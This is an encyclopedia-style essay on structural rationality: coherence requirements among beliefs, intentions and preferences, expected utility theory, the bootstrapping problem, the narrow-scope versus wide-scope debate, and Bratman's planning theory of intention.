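# Coherence requirements on mental states and the case for utility-maximising agents

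## Beliefs, intentions and preferences that fit together

Structural rationality means having beliefs, intentions, preferences and other attitudes that fit together. An agent (anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person) can be structurally rational whatever the merits of each attitude on its own. Philosophers began to treat structural rationality as a separate topic in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly in work on practical reasoning. Decision theory, the formal study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty, similarly sets conditions that an agent's preferences should jointly meet.

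Philosophers usually introduce coherence requirements through examples of people who violate them. In Daoust's example, Linda believes that she is a bank teller and also believes that she is not. Broome, in *Rationality*, describes someone who intends to visit Venice and believes that this will not happen without a ticket, yet does not intend to buy one. A traveller has cyclic preferences if they prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. Fink (2023), in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, counts all three patterns among those that philosophers commonly accept as irrational. We can recognise the irrationality without knowing whether Linda is a bank teller or which cities are worth visiting.

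### The attitudes

In *Coherence*, Worsnip defines an attitude as a stance that someone can take towards an object on the basis of reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of the stance. Headaches, perceptual experiences and memories are not attitudes, because people don't adopt them on the basis of reasons. The object of an attitude is often a proposition, something that can be true or false, but it can also be a thing, as when someone desires a chocolate bar.

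To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1, so someone who thinks rain is more likely than not might have a credence of 0.7 in rain. To desire something is to want it, and to intend to do something is to have settled on doing it. Desires can conflict without any fault on the agent's part. For example, a person may want to finish a novel tonight and also want an early night. But it would be a mistake to intend both while knowing that there is time for only one. Darwall (2003), in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, reports a related distinction from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, on which inconclusive reasons for acting can support a desire while conclusive ones support an intention.

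An agent prefers A to B when it judges A more desirable or more worthy of choice, and is indifferent when the two seem equally so. Some economists hold a "revealed preference" view, on which preferences merely represent what an agent chooses or would choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgement that explains choices. This reading suits a theory of coherence better because it makes a cycle of preferences a fault in the agent's thinking, not just an odd pattern in its choices.

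The would-be visitor to Venice has one intention and one belief, and is incoherent because a second intention is missing. Worsnip therefore also lets the absence of an attitude clash with attitudes the agent has.

### Two ways to be irrational

*Structural Rationality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) describes two people whom most people would call irrational. One is a woman who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, but does not intend to get on her bike. Her attitudes do not fit together. The other is a man who stakes his life savings on a horse race. His attitudes may fit together perfectly well, since he may want a fortune more than he wants security, think the race is his only chance of getting one, and intend exactly the bet that he believes will give him that chance. The problem is that he has strong reasons not to risk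 the money.

The gambler fails in substantive rationality, which means having the attitudes that one's reasons or evidence support. The relevant reasons are those the agent could know about. In *Rationality and Normativity*, Brunero describes a man whose coffee someone has secretly poisoned. There is a reason for him not to drink it, but he is not irrational if he does, because he could not have known about the poison.

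A person's beliefs can be both unsupported by the evidence and incoherent. Fogal (2017), in *On the Scope, Jurisdiction, and Application of Rationality and the Law*, imagines Tom, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but who lacks confidence in his own ability to fly after breaking his leg three times trying. Tom's belief that he is Superman goes against the evidence, and he is also incoherent because he fails to believe an obvious consequence of his beliefs. A conspiracy theorist may make only the first mistake, holding beliefs that are coherent but almost wholly unjustified.

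The best case for treating incoherence as a fault of its own is probably a pair of examples that Brunero takes from Kant. A physician intends to heal a patient but, through distraction, does not intend to prepare the medicine that the cure requires. A murderer intends to poison a victim but, also through distraction, does not intend to prepare the poison. Their reasons differ, since the physician ought to prepare the medicine and the murderer ought to give up the murder. Yet they seem to have made exactly the same mistake. It is hard to explain what they share by appealing only to reasons, but easy if there is a requirement to intend the means to one's ends, because both violate it. Philosophers still dispute whether responding to reasons and being coherent are ultimately separate kinds of rationality, and some, including Broome, use the word "rationality" only for coherence.

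### Four marks of structural rationality

Philosophers usually recognise a structural failing by four marks, each of which has some exceptions. The first is that the failing concerns a combination of attitudes. Linda's evidence presumably counts against one of her two beliefs, but her structural failing is that she holds both. Broome has suggested an exception: a single belief of the form "p and not-p" is structurally irrational by itself. Conversely, some combinations are bad for ordinary substantive reasons. There may be nothing wrong with intending to go to a job interview tomorrow, or with intending to wear swimming shorts tomorrow, but there is a substantive reason not to intend both.

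An observer can also recognise incoherence without deciding which attitude is at fault. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will think he should drop the first belief, and an anarcho-capitalist the second. Someone with no political views may have no opinion about which to drop, but all three can agree that Ravi's beliefs do not fit together.

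The observer does not need to know the agent's situation either. Whether it makes sense for a student to aim at medical school depends on their chances, the fees, and whether they would enjoy being a doctor. But if the student intends to go, believes that going requires sitting the entrance exam, and does not intend to sit it, the observer can see the fault without any of that information. Broome holds the stronger principle that rationality is a property of the mind, so two people whose minds are exactly alike are equally rational whatever their surroundings. A hotel guest who does not know that the building is on fire may have decisive reason to jump from the window, but Broome finds it implausible that this guest would be in any way rational to intend the jump.

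The remaining mark of incoherence is that it is formal, meaning that one can see it from the pattern of the attitudes, at least largely without regard to what they are about. The beliefs that p and that not-p clash whatever p is. Worsnip contrasts this with someone who believes that the cat has muddy paws and that the cat has not been outside. These beliefs are in tension, but only because of what cats and mud are usually like. The tension vanishes if the cat has been playing in a tub of mud in the kitchen, whereas no such fact could reconcile Linda's two beliefs.

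The traveller's preferences have all four marks. None of the three is objectionable alone. An observer can find fault with the set without knowing which preference to give up, what the traveller knows about the cities, or even that the options are cities, because the same pattern would be faulty for any options A, B and C.

Formal incoherence is broader than logical inconsistency, which holds only between propositions that cannot all be true. A credence of 0.7 in rain and a credence of 0.4 in no rain are incoherent because the rules of probability require the two to add up to 1, but they do not logically contradict each other. The intention to visit Venice does not contradict anything either. It is harder to say what all these clashes have in common. Daoust examines three strategies for defining "coherence" in this debate and argues that each has problems, so for now the agreed examples are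 more secure than any general definition.

### Where the idea came from

Philosophers came to separate coherence from reasons through an argument about desire. In the early 1980s many philosophers held that all of an agent's reasons depend on their desires or ends. Stephen Darwall named this view the "DBR thesis", for desire-based reasons, in *Impartial Reason* (1983), the first half of which attacks it. It is irrational not to intend the means that one believes one's end requires. According to one argument for the thesis, a person who does not intend the means is therefore failing to respond to a reason, and that reason must come from the end.

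An example adapted from Darwall's book shows an unwelcome consequence of accepting this. Jo intends to kill Jay as violently as possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one, so Jo is irrational. If the argument is sound, Jo has a strong reason to use the cleaver simply because Jo adopted a murderous end.

Darwall agreed that Jo is irrational but denied that the irrationality amounts to ignoring a reason. Jo violates a demand of what Darwall called "relative rationality", under which taking the means is rational only relative to the assumption that the end is worth pursuing. Darwall (1986) wrote in *Rational Agent, Rational Act* that, as far as this demand goes, abandoning the end is equally rational. Jo can therefore meet the demand by dropping the plan to kill Jay.

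This reply does not depend on thinking that desires never supply reasons. Darwall once thought so but had changed his mind by his 2003 article, where he argued that a grown woman's not wanting to eat her broccoli can be a reason for her parents to stop pressing her and for her to let herself leave it. In the same article he kept his account of means and ends. He argued that adopting an end commits a person to its being rational to achieve it, so it is irrational to keep the end while refusing the necessary means.

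Darwall treated decision theory in the same way. Its principles require an agent to do what maximises utility given the agent's own credences and preferences. On his reading, they require the agent's conduct to fit those attitudes but do not imply that the attitudes themselves are justified. But Darwall pointed out in 1986 that theories on which the rational act is always the one that maximises the agent's utility are presented as more than theories of relative rationality. They are supposed to identify which acts are rational without qualification. Preferences are transitive when anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, which is not true of the traveller. According to Terzis (1988), in *Darwall's Kantian Argument*, Darwall argues in a later chapter of *Impartial Reason* that decision theorists can intelligibly call intransitive preferences irrational only if there can be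 reasons for or against those preferences.

Broome (1999), in *Normative requirements (Rationality, correct reasoning)*, widened the idea from means and ends to reasoning in general. Broome argued that correct reasoning, about what to believe as well as what to do, follows "normative requirements" rather than reasons, and traced several mistakes by other philosophers to a confusion of the two. Scanlon (2007), in *Structural Irrationality*, appears to have been the first to use that term in its present sense. The main dispute in later work was over what logical form such requirements take, and whether a requirement on a combination of attitudes ever yields a requirement to have one particular attitude.

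### Utility, and how far fit can go

In decision theory, utility is a number that represents how desirable an option is to the agent. Suppose a second traveller ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third. This ranking does not show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring the difference with a lottery. The traveller compares a certain trip to Bangkok with a ticket that leads to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the chances are adjusted until the traveller is indifferent between the two.

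Suppose that this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. The expected utility of the ticket is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4

Since the traveller finds Bangkok exactly as desirable as the ticket, Bangkok also has a utility of 3/4. A ticket with even chances has an expected utility of 1/2, so under expected utility theory the traveller should prefer Bangkok to it. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has a utility of 4 and the even-chance ticket has an expected utility of 3, so the ranking is unchanged.

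The expected utility sum doesn't limit what the traveller may like. David Hume remarked that someone could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one finger without going against reason. Broome takes this to mean that such a preference need not violate any requirement of rationality, however strong the reasons against it. An agent with this preference could maximise expected utility as well as anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable, so the theory concerns structural rationality.

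The two subjects also share at least one requirement, which is that preferences must not form a cycle. No assignment of utilities can fit the first traveller's preferences. If Cardiff has a higher utility than Bangkok, and Bangkok a higher utility than Amsterdam, then Cardiff has a higher utility than Amsterdam, so the traveller cannot also prefer Amsterdam to Cardiff and be maximising utility. The harder question is how far requirements of fit can take us towards an agent that maximises expected utility.

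Avoiding cycles is not enough to make someone an expected-utility maximiser. A third traveller might agree with the second about the cities but rank every ticket by the worst city it could lead to. These preferences contain no cycle, yet this traveller considers a ticket with a 99 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 1 per cent chance of Amsterdam no better than a certain trip to Amsterdam, although its expected utility is 0.99 against 0. This is extraordinarily cautious, but it is much less obvious that it is incoherent in the sense that Linda is, and a defender of expected utility has to show that it is.

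The requirement that the visitor to Venice violates concerns only one end and one means, whereas the traditional decision-theoretic view, as the philosopher Kim describes it, holds that instrumental rationality demands coherence among all of an agent's beliefs and desires at once. Kim thinks that psychological evidence is a problem for such a broad demand, because people often construct their preferences for a decision only when they face it. Kim proposes starting instead from smaller coherence demands, each tied to a particular goal.

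## Why coherence requirements do not yield reasons for single attitudes

Enkrasia is the requirement to intend to do what one believes one ought to do. An employee is akratic, meaning that she violates this requirement, if she believes she ought to report a fault at work but does not intend to report it. The obvious way to state the requirement is that if you believe you ought to do something, rationality requires you to intend to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this wording to the case of Ava, a misguided environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life.

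### Bootstrapping

Many philosophers assume that people ought to be rational, or at least have some reason to be. Together with the obvious wording of enkrasia, that assumption leads to a terrible conclusion about Ava:

1. If Ava believes that she ought to extinguish human life, rationality requires her to intend to extinguish it.
2. Ava believes that she ought to extinguish human life.
3. So rationality requires her to intend to extinguish it.
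4. If rationality requires Ava to have an attitude, she ought to have it.
5. So Ava ought to intend to extinguish human life.

Only Ava's opinion has changed, and it is wrong. Philosophers use "bootstrapping" to mean giving oneself a reason merely by adopting a belief or an intention. Rippon, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, cites a 1981 article by Michael Bratman for an early discussion of the problem. In an example from Fink, in *The Property of Rationality*, someone spikes your coffee with a pill that makes you believe you ought to kill yourself. You had no reason to intend this before drinking the coffee, and it is hard to see how the pill could have given you one.

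The same argument applies to other coherence requirements. If intending an end meant that one ought to intend the means, Jo, the would-be killer in Darwall's example, ought to intend to use the cleaver. *The Normativity of Rationality*, an introduction to this debate, gives a parallel case in which someone believes a proposition out of wishful thinking, despite conclusive evidence against it. If believing something meant that one ought not to believe its opposite, this person ought not to believe what the evidence proves.

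Weakening step 4, so that Ava has only *some* reason to do what rationality requires, does not help much. She would then have some reason to intend to extinguish human life, but on the face of it she has none. The weaker premise also fails to explain what is wrong with incoherence. Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* describes a visitor to a fair who intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes that this requires standing in line, but does not intend to stand in line. The visitor is definitely making a mistake, whereas people often go against some reason without making a mistake, because they have better reasons for what they do.

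This problem also arises for people who think that reasons depend on desires. On one such theory, an agent ought to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest present desires, taken as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a man whose strongest desire is for health, but who intends out of habit to have a smoke and believes that he must light up to do so. Even on this theory, it is not true that he ought to intend to light up.

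### Narrow and wide scope

Symbols make it easier to see what one could change in step 1. Let BO(X) mean that the agent believes that they ought to do X, let I(X) mean that the agent intends to do X, and let R(...) mean that rationality requires whatever stands in the brackets. The arrow stands for a "material" conditional, which is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. The rule applied to Ava has this form:

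Narrow scope: BO(X) → R(I(X))

It is "narrow" because R covers only the intention. The alternative puts the whole conditional inside the brackets:

Wide scope: R(BO(X) → I(X))

Modus ponens is the rule of logic that lets us infer q from "p → q" and p. Applied to the narrow-scope form, it gives

BO(X) → R(I(X))
BO(X)
therefore R(I(X))

and this is the inference from steps 1 and 2 to step 3. Philosophers call it detachment, because it separates a requirement to have one particular attitude from the condition attached to it. Modus ponens does not apply to the wide-scope form, in which the conditional is only part of what rationality requires. To reach R(I(X)) from there, we would need an extra principle known as factual detachment:

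from p and R(p → q), infer R(q)

Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, points out that the matching inference about necessity is a recognised fallacy. Necessarily, if Tom is a bachelor, then he is unmarried. Tom is a bachelor, but it does not follow that he is necessarily unmarried, since he could have married last year. Anyone who uses factual detachment for requirements or reasons therefore has to argue for it.

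Under the wide-scope form, Ava can comply either by forming the intention to extinguish human life or by ceasing to believe that she ought to. If she ought to comply, it follows only that she ought not to have the belief without the intention. The same answer works for Jo and for the wishful thinker, who can give up the unsupported belief.

Fink notes that the two forms also differ when someone believes both that she ought to resign and that she ought not to. The narrow-scope form requires her both to intend to resign and to intend not to. The wide-scope form lets her comply by dropping one of the beliefs and following the other.

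An akratic person violates a requirement under either form. Broome has offered a proof that replacing one form with the other never changes which combinations of attitudes are fully rational. Fink accepts the theorem but argues that it leaves out some possible requirements, such as one against intending something you know will lead you to have an attitude that rationality forbids. In simple cases like Ava's, though, the choice of scope affects what she must do to become coherent and, if there are reasons to be rational, what she has reason to do.

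One could also keep the narrow-scope form and reject step 4, by denying that people necessarily have reason to be rational. The bootstrapping argument does not refute this view. But the narrow-scope form looks doubtful even without step 4. Suppose Ava realises that her belief is crazy, gives it up, and never forms the intention. It is implausible that she has thereby failed to do something rationality required of her, as Way argues about such cases in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*.

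### Broome's normative requirements

In "Normative requirements", Broome treated the demands of coherence as a relation between attitudes. Believing a proposition normatively requires believing what follows from it, and intending an end normatively requires intending the means. This relation implies the wide-scope claim that you ought to have the second attitude if you have the first. It is more than that claim because it also has a direction, from the end to the means.

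Broome's simplest argument for this concerns belief. Every proposition entails itself. If believing something gave you a reason to believe whatever it entails, then believing that astrology works would give you a reason to believe that astrology works, and every belief would justify itself. The wide-scope claim avoids this result because it implies only that you ought to believe that astrology works if you believe that astrology works, and nobody can fail to do that.

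When an agent ought to have one attitude, it can still follow that the agent ought to have another. Preparing the medicine serves the physician's end of healing a patient in the same way that preparing the poison serves the murderer's end. The physician ought to intend to prepare the medicine because the physician ought to have the end of healing the patient. The murderer ought to give up the murder, so it doesn't follow from the murderer's end that the murderer ought to intend to prepare the poison.

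Broome wanted to say that a person's practical reasoning can require them to go sailing even when it is not true that they ought to go, for example because the reasoning started from a mistake. Shackel (2014) objects to Broome's account in *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity*. If all the normative force lies in the relation between the person's attitudes and going sailing, none is left for going sailing itself, and Shackel thinks that rationality then cannot guide anyone towards doing anything in particular.

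Shackel's solution is to distinguish two kinds of normativity. The first is a standard of correctness, such as the rules of chess, and breaking it need not be wrong in any serious sense. The second, which he calls "directivity", is the force of what one really ought to do. Someone who wants to poison a wealthy aunt may be rationally required to use cyanide in the first sense, as a chess player is required to move a bishop diagonally, but it does not follow that anyone ought to give her cyanide.

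Broome had moved some way in this direction by 2005. He observed that requirements come from many sources: prudence requires you to test the water before getting into the shower, grammar requires verbs to agree with their subjects, and convention requires you to offer your right hand for shaking. Whether you have a reason to do what a source requires is always a further question. Broome admitted that he had been careless in using "ought" for the requirements of rationality, and said he was now agnostic about whether they necessarily give us reasons. The wide-scope view is therefore more modest than it was in 1999, when his wording implied that we ought to be coherent.

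### Following one's conscience and rationalising

Suppose the employee who believes that she ought to report the fault finds the prospect unpleasant. She realises that she is not going to report it, and on that basis decides that she need not. She is no longer akratic, but changing her mind in this way seems much worse than forming the intention to report it.

Mark Schroeder and Niko Kolodny have both used this asymmetry against the wide-scope view. Schroeder objects that the view does not distinguish between following your conscience and rationalising, since both make you comply with wide-scope enkrasia. Means-end coherence raises a similar worry. A traveller who intends to visit Venice but does not intend to buy a ticket could become coherent by ceasing to believe that the visit requires one, but it would be absurd to drop the belief for that reason. By contrast, the narrow-scope form of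 enkrasia requires the employee to respond in only one way, by intending to report the fault.

Broome answers by adding basing prohibitions, which forbid holding or dropping one attitude on the basis of another. Rationality permits the employee to base her intention on her belief about what she ought to do, but prohibits her from dropping that belief on the basis of lacking the intention. Way gives a similar reply and argues that we need principles of this kind anyway. A person who has excellent evidence for a belief but holds it out of wishful thinking is not rational in having it, even though it is a rational belief to have. If believing what the evidence supports is not enough for rationality, we should not expect satisfying enkrasia to be enough either.

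Way also suggests that basing principles might work in such a way that an attitude is a good basis for another only if the correctness of the first guarantees the correctness of the second, much as true premises in a valid argument guarantee a true conclusion. If the employee is right that she ought to report the fault, then it is correct for her to intend to report it. But she could be right that she will not report it and still be wrong to stop believing that she ought to, because people do not always do what they ought to do.

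Schroeder replies that if the extra principle forbids the employee to give up her belief about what she ought to do, she can satisfy both it and wide-scope enkrasia only by forming the intention, so the two together amount to the narrow-scope requirement. Way answers that the extra principle need not be so strong. It forbids her to drop the belief on a bad basis, but she may still drop it on a good one, such as discovering that someone else has already reported the fault. Ava can likewise be rational without intending anything terrible, by re-examining her argument for extinguishing human life and seeing that it is no good.

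I think this answers the charge that symmetry makes the wide-scope view false, but it also shows that the view is incomplete. *The Normativity of Rationality* raises the further worry that the extra principles might make the wide-scope requirements redundant. Principles that only prohibit basing attitudes on inappropriate grounds could not replace them. Kant's distracted physician, who intends to heal the patient but not to prepare the medicine, is incoherent without having based any attitude on anything inappropriate. Replacing the wide-scope requirement would take rules that direct people to form particular attitudes.

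Kolodny accepts some rules of this sort. He thinks that rationality governs the processes of forming and revising attitudes, and he argues in *State or process requirements?* (Kolodny 2007) that some of these process requirements have narrow scope. He grants that bootstrapping would follow if there were reasons to comply with them, so he gives up step 4. His demand for a reason to be rational has become a separate problem.

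### From reasons to means

Even if logic does not allow detachment from a wide-scope requirement, a conclusion about a single attitude might follow from the way reasons carry over from ends to means. Someone who ought to attend a conference has a reason to buy a plane ticket. If Ava has a reason to be coherent, perhaps she has a reason to take each of the steps that would make her coherent.

Raz (2005) makes a similar argument in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*. Suppose a woman has a reason to take the means if she intends the end. She violates it only if she keeps the end and fails to take the means, so she can conform either by taking the means or by abandoning the end. Raz holds that people have reason to do what makes them conform to their reasons. The woman therefore has a reason to take the means and an equally strong reason to abandon the end, though no reason to do both. By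 the same argument, Ava has a reason to intend to extinguish human life. Like Broome, Raz finds this kind of result unacceptable, and he blames the assumption that coherence requirements give us reasons.

Broome denies that having a reason to do one of two things gives you a reason to do each of them. Suppose you have a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. You could do so by eating lunch or by killing yourself. Broome thinks you plainly have no reason to kill yourself, and that avoiding hunger does not count even slightly in favour of it.

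Raz (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality*, objects that strong reasons to stay alive do not rule out an opposing reason, because a reason can exist and still be heavily outweighed. He suggests that we may hesitate to mention such a reason only because calling something "a reason" usually implies that it is fairly weighty.

The disagreement matters less for the wide-scope view than it seems. *The Normativity of Rationality* observes that if, as Raz's principle says, there is a reason for every way of doing what you should, then whenever you should not do something, you have a reason to do each thing incompatible with it. For example, because you should not shout at a colleague, you would have a reason to do anything that would prevent you from shouting, however terrible. So if Raz's principle is true, everyone already has countless weak reasons for terrible acts, whether or not there are reasons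 to be coherent, and if it is false, his argument fails. Raz also agrees with Broome that it does not follow that anyone *ought* to take the means.

Kieran Setiya, drawing partly on work by Patricia Greenspan, relies on the harder-to-reject principle that if you should do something and there is only one way to do it, you should do it that way. In his example, you intend to smoke, believe that this requires buying cigarettes, and are psychologically unable to drop either attitude. You can then be coherent only by intending to buy cigarettes, so if you should be coherent, you should intend to buy them. By the same reasoning, if Ava cannot give up her belief, she should intend to extinguish human life.

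Defenders of wide scope have offered several replies. Greenspan suggests that nobody has an intention they are psychologically unable to change, though this would not help with Ava, whose fixed attitude is a belief. Bratman thinks that the reason to be coherent comes from the value of governing oneself, and that this reason lapses when the agent cannot change the relevant attitudes. Broome rejects Setiya's principle, and Way proposes restricting it. Setiya concludes that the apparent requirements on intentions are really requirements on the beliefs that go with them, to which a principle about means and ends does not apply.

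Setiya's argument is a stronger objection than Raz's because it yields a "should" and not just a faint reason. But it assumes that Ava should be coherent. Way concedes that objections of this sort defeat the claim that people always ought to satisfy wide-scope requirements, but maintains that the irrationality lies in the combination of attitudes. Without the claim that Ava ought to be coherent in every case, Setiya's principle has no "should" to pass on to her intention.

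### Requirements that span time

So far the belief and the intention have belonged to the same moment. Some philosophers prefer requirements that link attitudes at different times, partly because only these seem able to guide reasoning as it goes forward. It also seems unfair to criticise people for taking a little while to adjust their attitudes to something they have just learned. A wide-scope version of enkrasia that spans time might be:

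R(not-BO(X) on Monday, or I(X) on Tuesday)

Suppose Ava has her terrible belief on Monday. By Tuesday she cannot change what she believed on Monday, so she can comply only by intending to extinguish human life. A requirement to have that one intention seems to follow, just as it did from the narrow-scope form. Even if Ava drops the belief on Monday night, she violates this requirement on Tuesday unless she forms the intention.

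The obvious repair is to add a third way of complying:

R(not-BO(X) on Monday, or not-BO(X) on Tuesday, or I(X) on Tuesday)

Ava can now comply by changing her mind. But anyone who satisfies ordinary enkrasia on Tuesday also satisfies this requirement. It differs only in excusing people who did not yet have the belief on Monday. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it remains controversial whether any wide-scope requirement that spans time can avoid detachment without reducing to a requirement on a single moment.

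Such requirements may also be less necessary than they seem. Raz points out that he can intend to visit a friend in Covent Garden tonight without yet intending to go by bus, by taxi or on foot, and that someone can intend to retire to the seaside in twenty years without intending any means to it. Broome's formula for means-end coherence, which concerns a single time, seems to allow for this. It applies only to someone who believes that the means will not come about unless they intend it *now*, and Raz knows that he can choose his route later. Under Broome's formula, someone who needs a moment to take in a new belief is still incoherent, but one could say that the incoherence is brief and blameless.

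Some requirements seem to be essentially about more than one time, such as a requirement not to abandon intentions arbitrarily. These need not lead to bootstrapping, because an agent who finds a good reason to reconsider an intention does not abandon it arbitrarily.

### A ban on combinations

Critics also object that the wide-scope view gets the meaning of "if" wrong. Many philosophers of language deny that an ordinary sentence such as "If you smoke, you ought to smoke outside" means that you ought to make a certain conditional true. On one influential account, the "if" clause limits which situations the "ought" is about. This would be a serious problem if the wide-scope view depended on a theory of how such sentences work in English.

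But the view can do without "if". A material conditional is false in only one case, when its left side is true and its right side is false, so to require the conditional is to forbid that case:

R(not [BO(X) and not-I(X)])

Rationality requires you not to believe that you ought to do something while not intending to do it. This ban is symmetric and does not allow detachment, so it keeps the features that distinguish wide scope from narrow scope. A defender of wide scope can then accept whatever account of English conditionals turns out to be correct. Worsnip, for example, combines a wide-scope view of coherence with a fairly orthodox account of sentences containing "if" and "ought".

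The ban also suits preferences, because a pattern of preferences often has no natural division into a condition and a consequence. For example, the traveller's preferences among Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam form a cycle. A narrow-scope requirement of transitivity would require the traveller, given any two of these preferences, to reverse the third. The traveller would therefore have to reverse all three, which would produce a cycle in the opposite direction. A ban on the cycle requires only that the traveller not have all three preferences together.

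A combination of attitudes can be irrational even when nothing is wrong with any one of them. Suppose a woman's reasons permit her to go to the supermarket today but do not require it, and her evidence shows that she can get there only by bike. She may intend to go, she should believe that she must cycle to get there, and she may lack the intention to cycle. But she is irrational if all three are true of her at once. Kolodny and the philosopher Errol Lord have suggested that adopting the intention to go can change her reasons, so that she then ought to intend to cycle. That would be a mild form of bootstrapping, limited to ends that her reasons already permit. The ban on the combination explains her mistake without bootstrapping, and leaves her free to stay at home.

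## Consistency between beliefs and intentions

Once a woman has decided to go to the supermarket, she can stop asking whether to go and start asking how. Merely wanting to go would not have settled the first question. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman 1987) builds a theory of intention around this difference. Bratman's "planning theory" treats intentions as a separate kind of mental state, whereas some earlier philosophers had tried to reduce them to combinations of desires and beliefs. It explains the requirements on intentions by how people use plans.

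### Why people form intentions

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future when they could decide what to do when the time comes. One answer is that deliberation takes time, and people often have too little of it when they need to act. People also need to coordinate their actions over time and with one another. In Bratman's example, he is staying at a hotel and intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. This intention lets him arrange the rest of his weekend around the flight, and his spouse can plan to meet him when he lands.

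Deciding can settle a question that desires and beliefs leave open. If a traveller finds two flights equally attractive, he can still pick one. After that, he will normally not reconsider unless a relevant belief or desire changes, and on Sunday evening the intention will normally control what he does. He also now has to work out how to get to the airport, since plans usually start out partial and the planner fills in the means step by step. A desire to be home by Monday commits him to much less, because he could have it all weekend without booking anything.

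### Four requirements

People cannot coordinate much around a plan they cannot carry out. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, uses this to explain why intentions have to be consistent even though desires do not. He calls a person's intentions "weakly consistent" if a single plan containing all of them could be carried out. They are "strongly consistent" if that plan could be carried out in a world where the person's beliefs are true. He argues that rationality demands strong consistency, other things being equal.

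Three of the requirements below follow from strong consistency, and means-end coherence is a separate requirement. Let B(p) mean that the agent believes p. I(X) again means that the agent intends X, and R(...) means that rationality requires what is in the brackets. The agent has all these attitudes at the same time.

- No contradictory intentions: R(not [I(X) and I(not-X)])
- No intending the impossible: R(not [I(X) and B(X is impossible)])
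- Joint achievability: R(not [I(X) and I(Y) and B(not both X and Y)]), and likewise for larger sets of intentions and beliefs
- Means-end coherence: R(not [I(E) and B(E only if M) and B(M only if I(M)) and not-I(M)])

The formula for means-end coherence comes from Broome, who illustrates its third clause with an example about the Queen. She intends to catch a plane at ten and believes that she will catch it only if she is awake at six. But she is getting up at five to feed the corgis, so she will be awake at six anyway. She can therefore be perfectly rational without intending to be awake at six.

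Bratman's Sunday example shows how someone might violate each requirement. If he had promised his spouse to catch the flight and his host to miss it, and intended to keep both promises, his intentions would contradict each other. Joint achievability is easier to violate. He plans to meet an old friend on Sunday afternoon, and there is an afternoon limo to the airport. Intending to meet the friend does not contradict intending to take the limo, and he could do either, but he cannot rationally intend both because he believes he cannot do both. He could keep his plan to meet the friend and intend to take a cab or a bus afterward.

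On Saturday, a traveller who intends to catch a flight need not yet have chosen between the cab and the bus. By six on Sunday, however, he may believe that he will catch the flight only if he takes one of them, and that he will take one only if he now intends to. If he believes this and still intends to catch the flight, but does not intend to take either, he is means-end incoherent. If he learns that the airline has cancelled the flight, he cannot rationally still intend to catch it. Until he learns this, his intention to catch the flight is consistent with his beliefs, even if it has already been cancelled.

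Strong consistency also forbids intending to do something while believing that one won't do it, even if one could, but it allows doubt about whether one will. Bratman describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home but knows that, once on his bike, he tends to go onto "automatic pilot". He believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't, and his intention is not irrational.

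Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, accepts that people who violate Broome's formula are irrational but argues that it misses many others. Someone might intend to become an opera singer, believe that this requires singing lessons, and never form the intention to take any. Because there is no deadline, they may never believe that they must form it *now*, in which case the formula does not apply. The formula also permits some terrible choices of means, such as taking a taxi to work every day and keeping it waiting until five with the meter running. Cullity proposes an additional requirement that spans time. Roughly, if you keep an end throughout some period, and believe throughout that you will need to have settled on a suitable means by a certain date, then you must have settled on one when you believe that the date has come. This requirement covers the singer if they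 believe, say, that they must settle on lessons while they are still young. Cullity admits that it does not cover the commuter, because wasting money on taxis need not frustrate any end that they have now.

### Acting on an intention or repudiating it

Bratman could satisfy all four requirements by giving up the trip. Broome (2001) argues in *Are intentions reasons?* that even if he doesn't give it up, his decision to fly is not a reason for him to fly. Suppose you have no reason for or against some act, and you happen to decide on it. If your intention were a reason, you would now have a reason for the act and none against it, so you ought to do it. Broome finds it implausible that just deciding on an act could make it something you ought to do.

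A defender of intentions as reasons might accept this result, since a decision between indifferent options does little harm. Cullity's version is harder to accept. A man believes that he has decisive reason to take a drug that will actually make him ill. Suppose that deciding to take it would give him a reason of a certain strength to do so. If the drug is deadly, the reason against taking it is far stronger. But if the drug is mild enough, the reason against taking it is slightly weaker than the one his decision would provide. Before he decides, he ought not to take this milder drug and is wrong to think that he should. Deciding to take it because of this mistaken belief would make the belief true.

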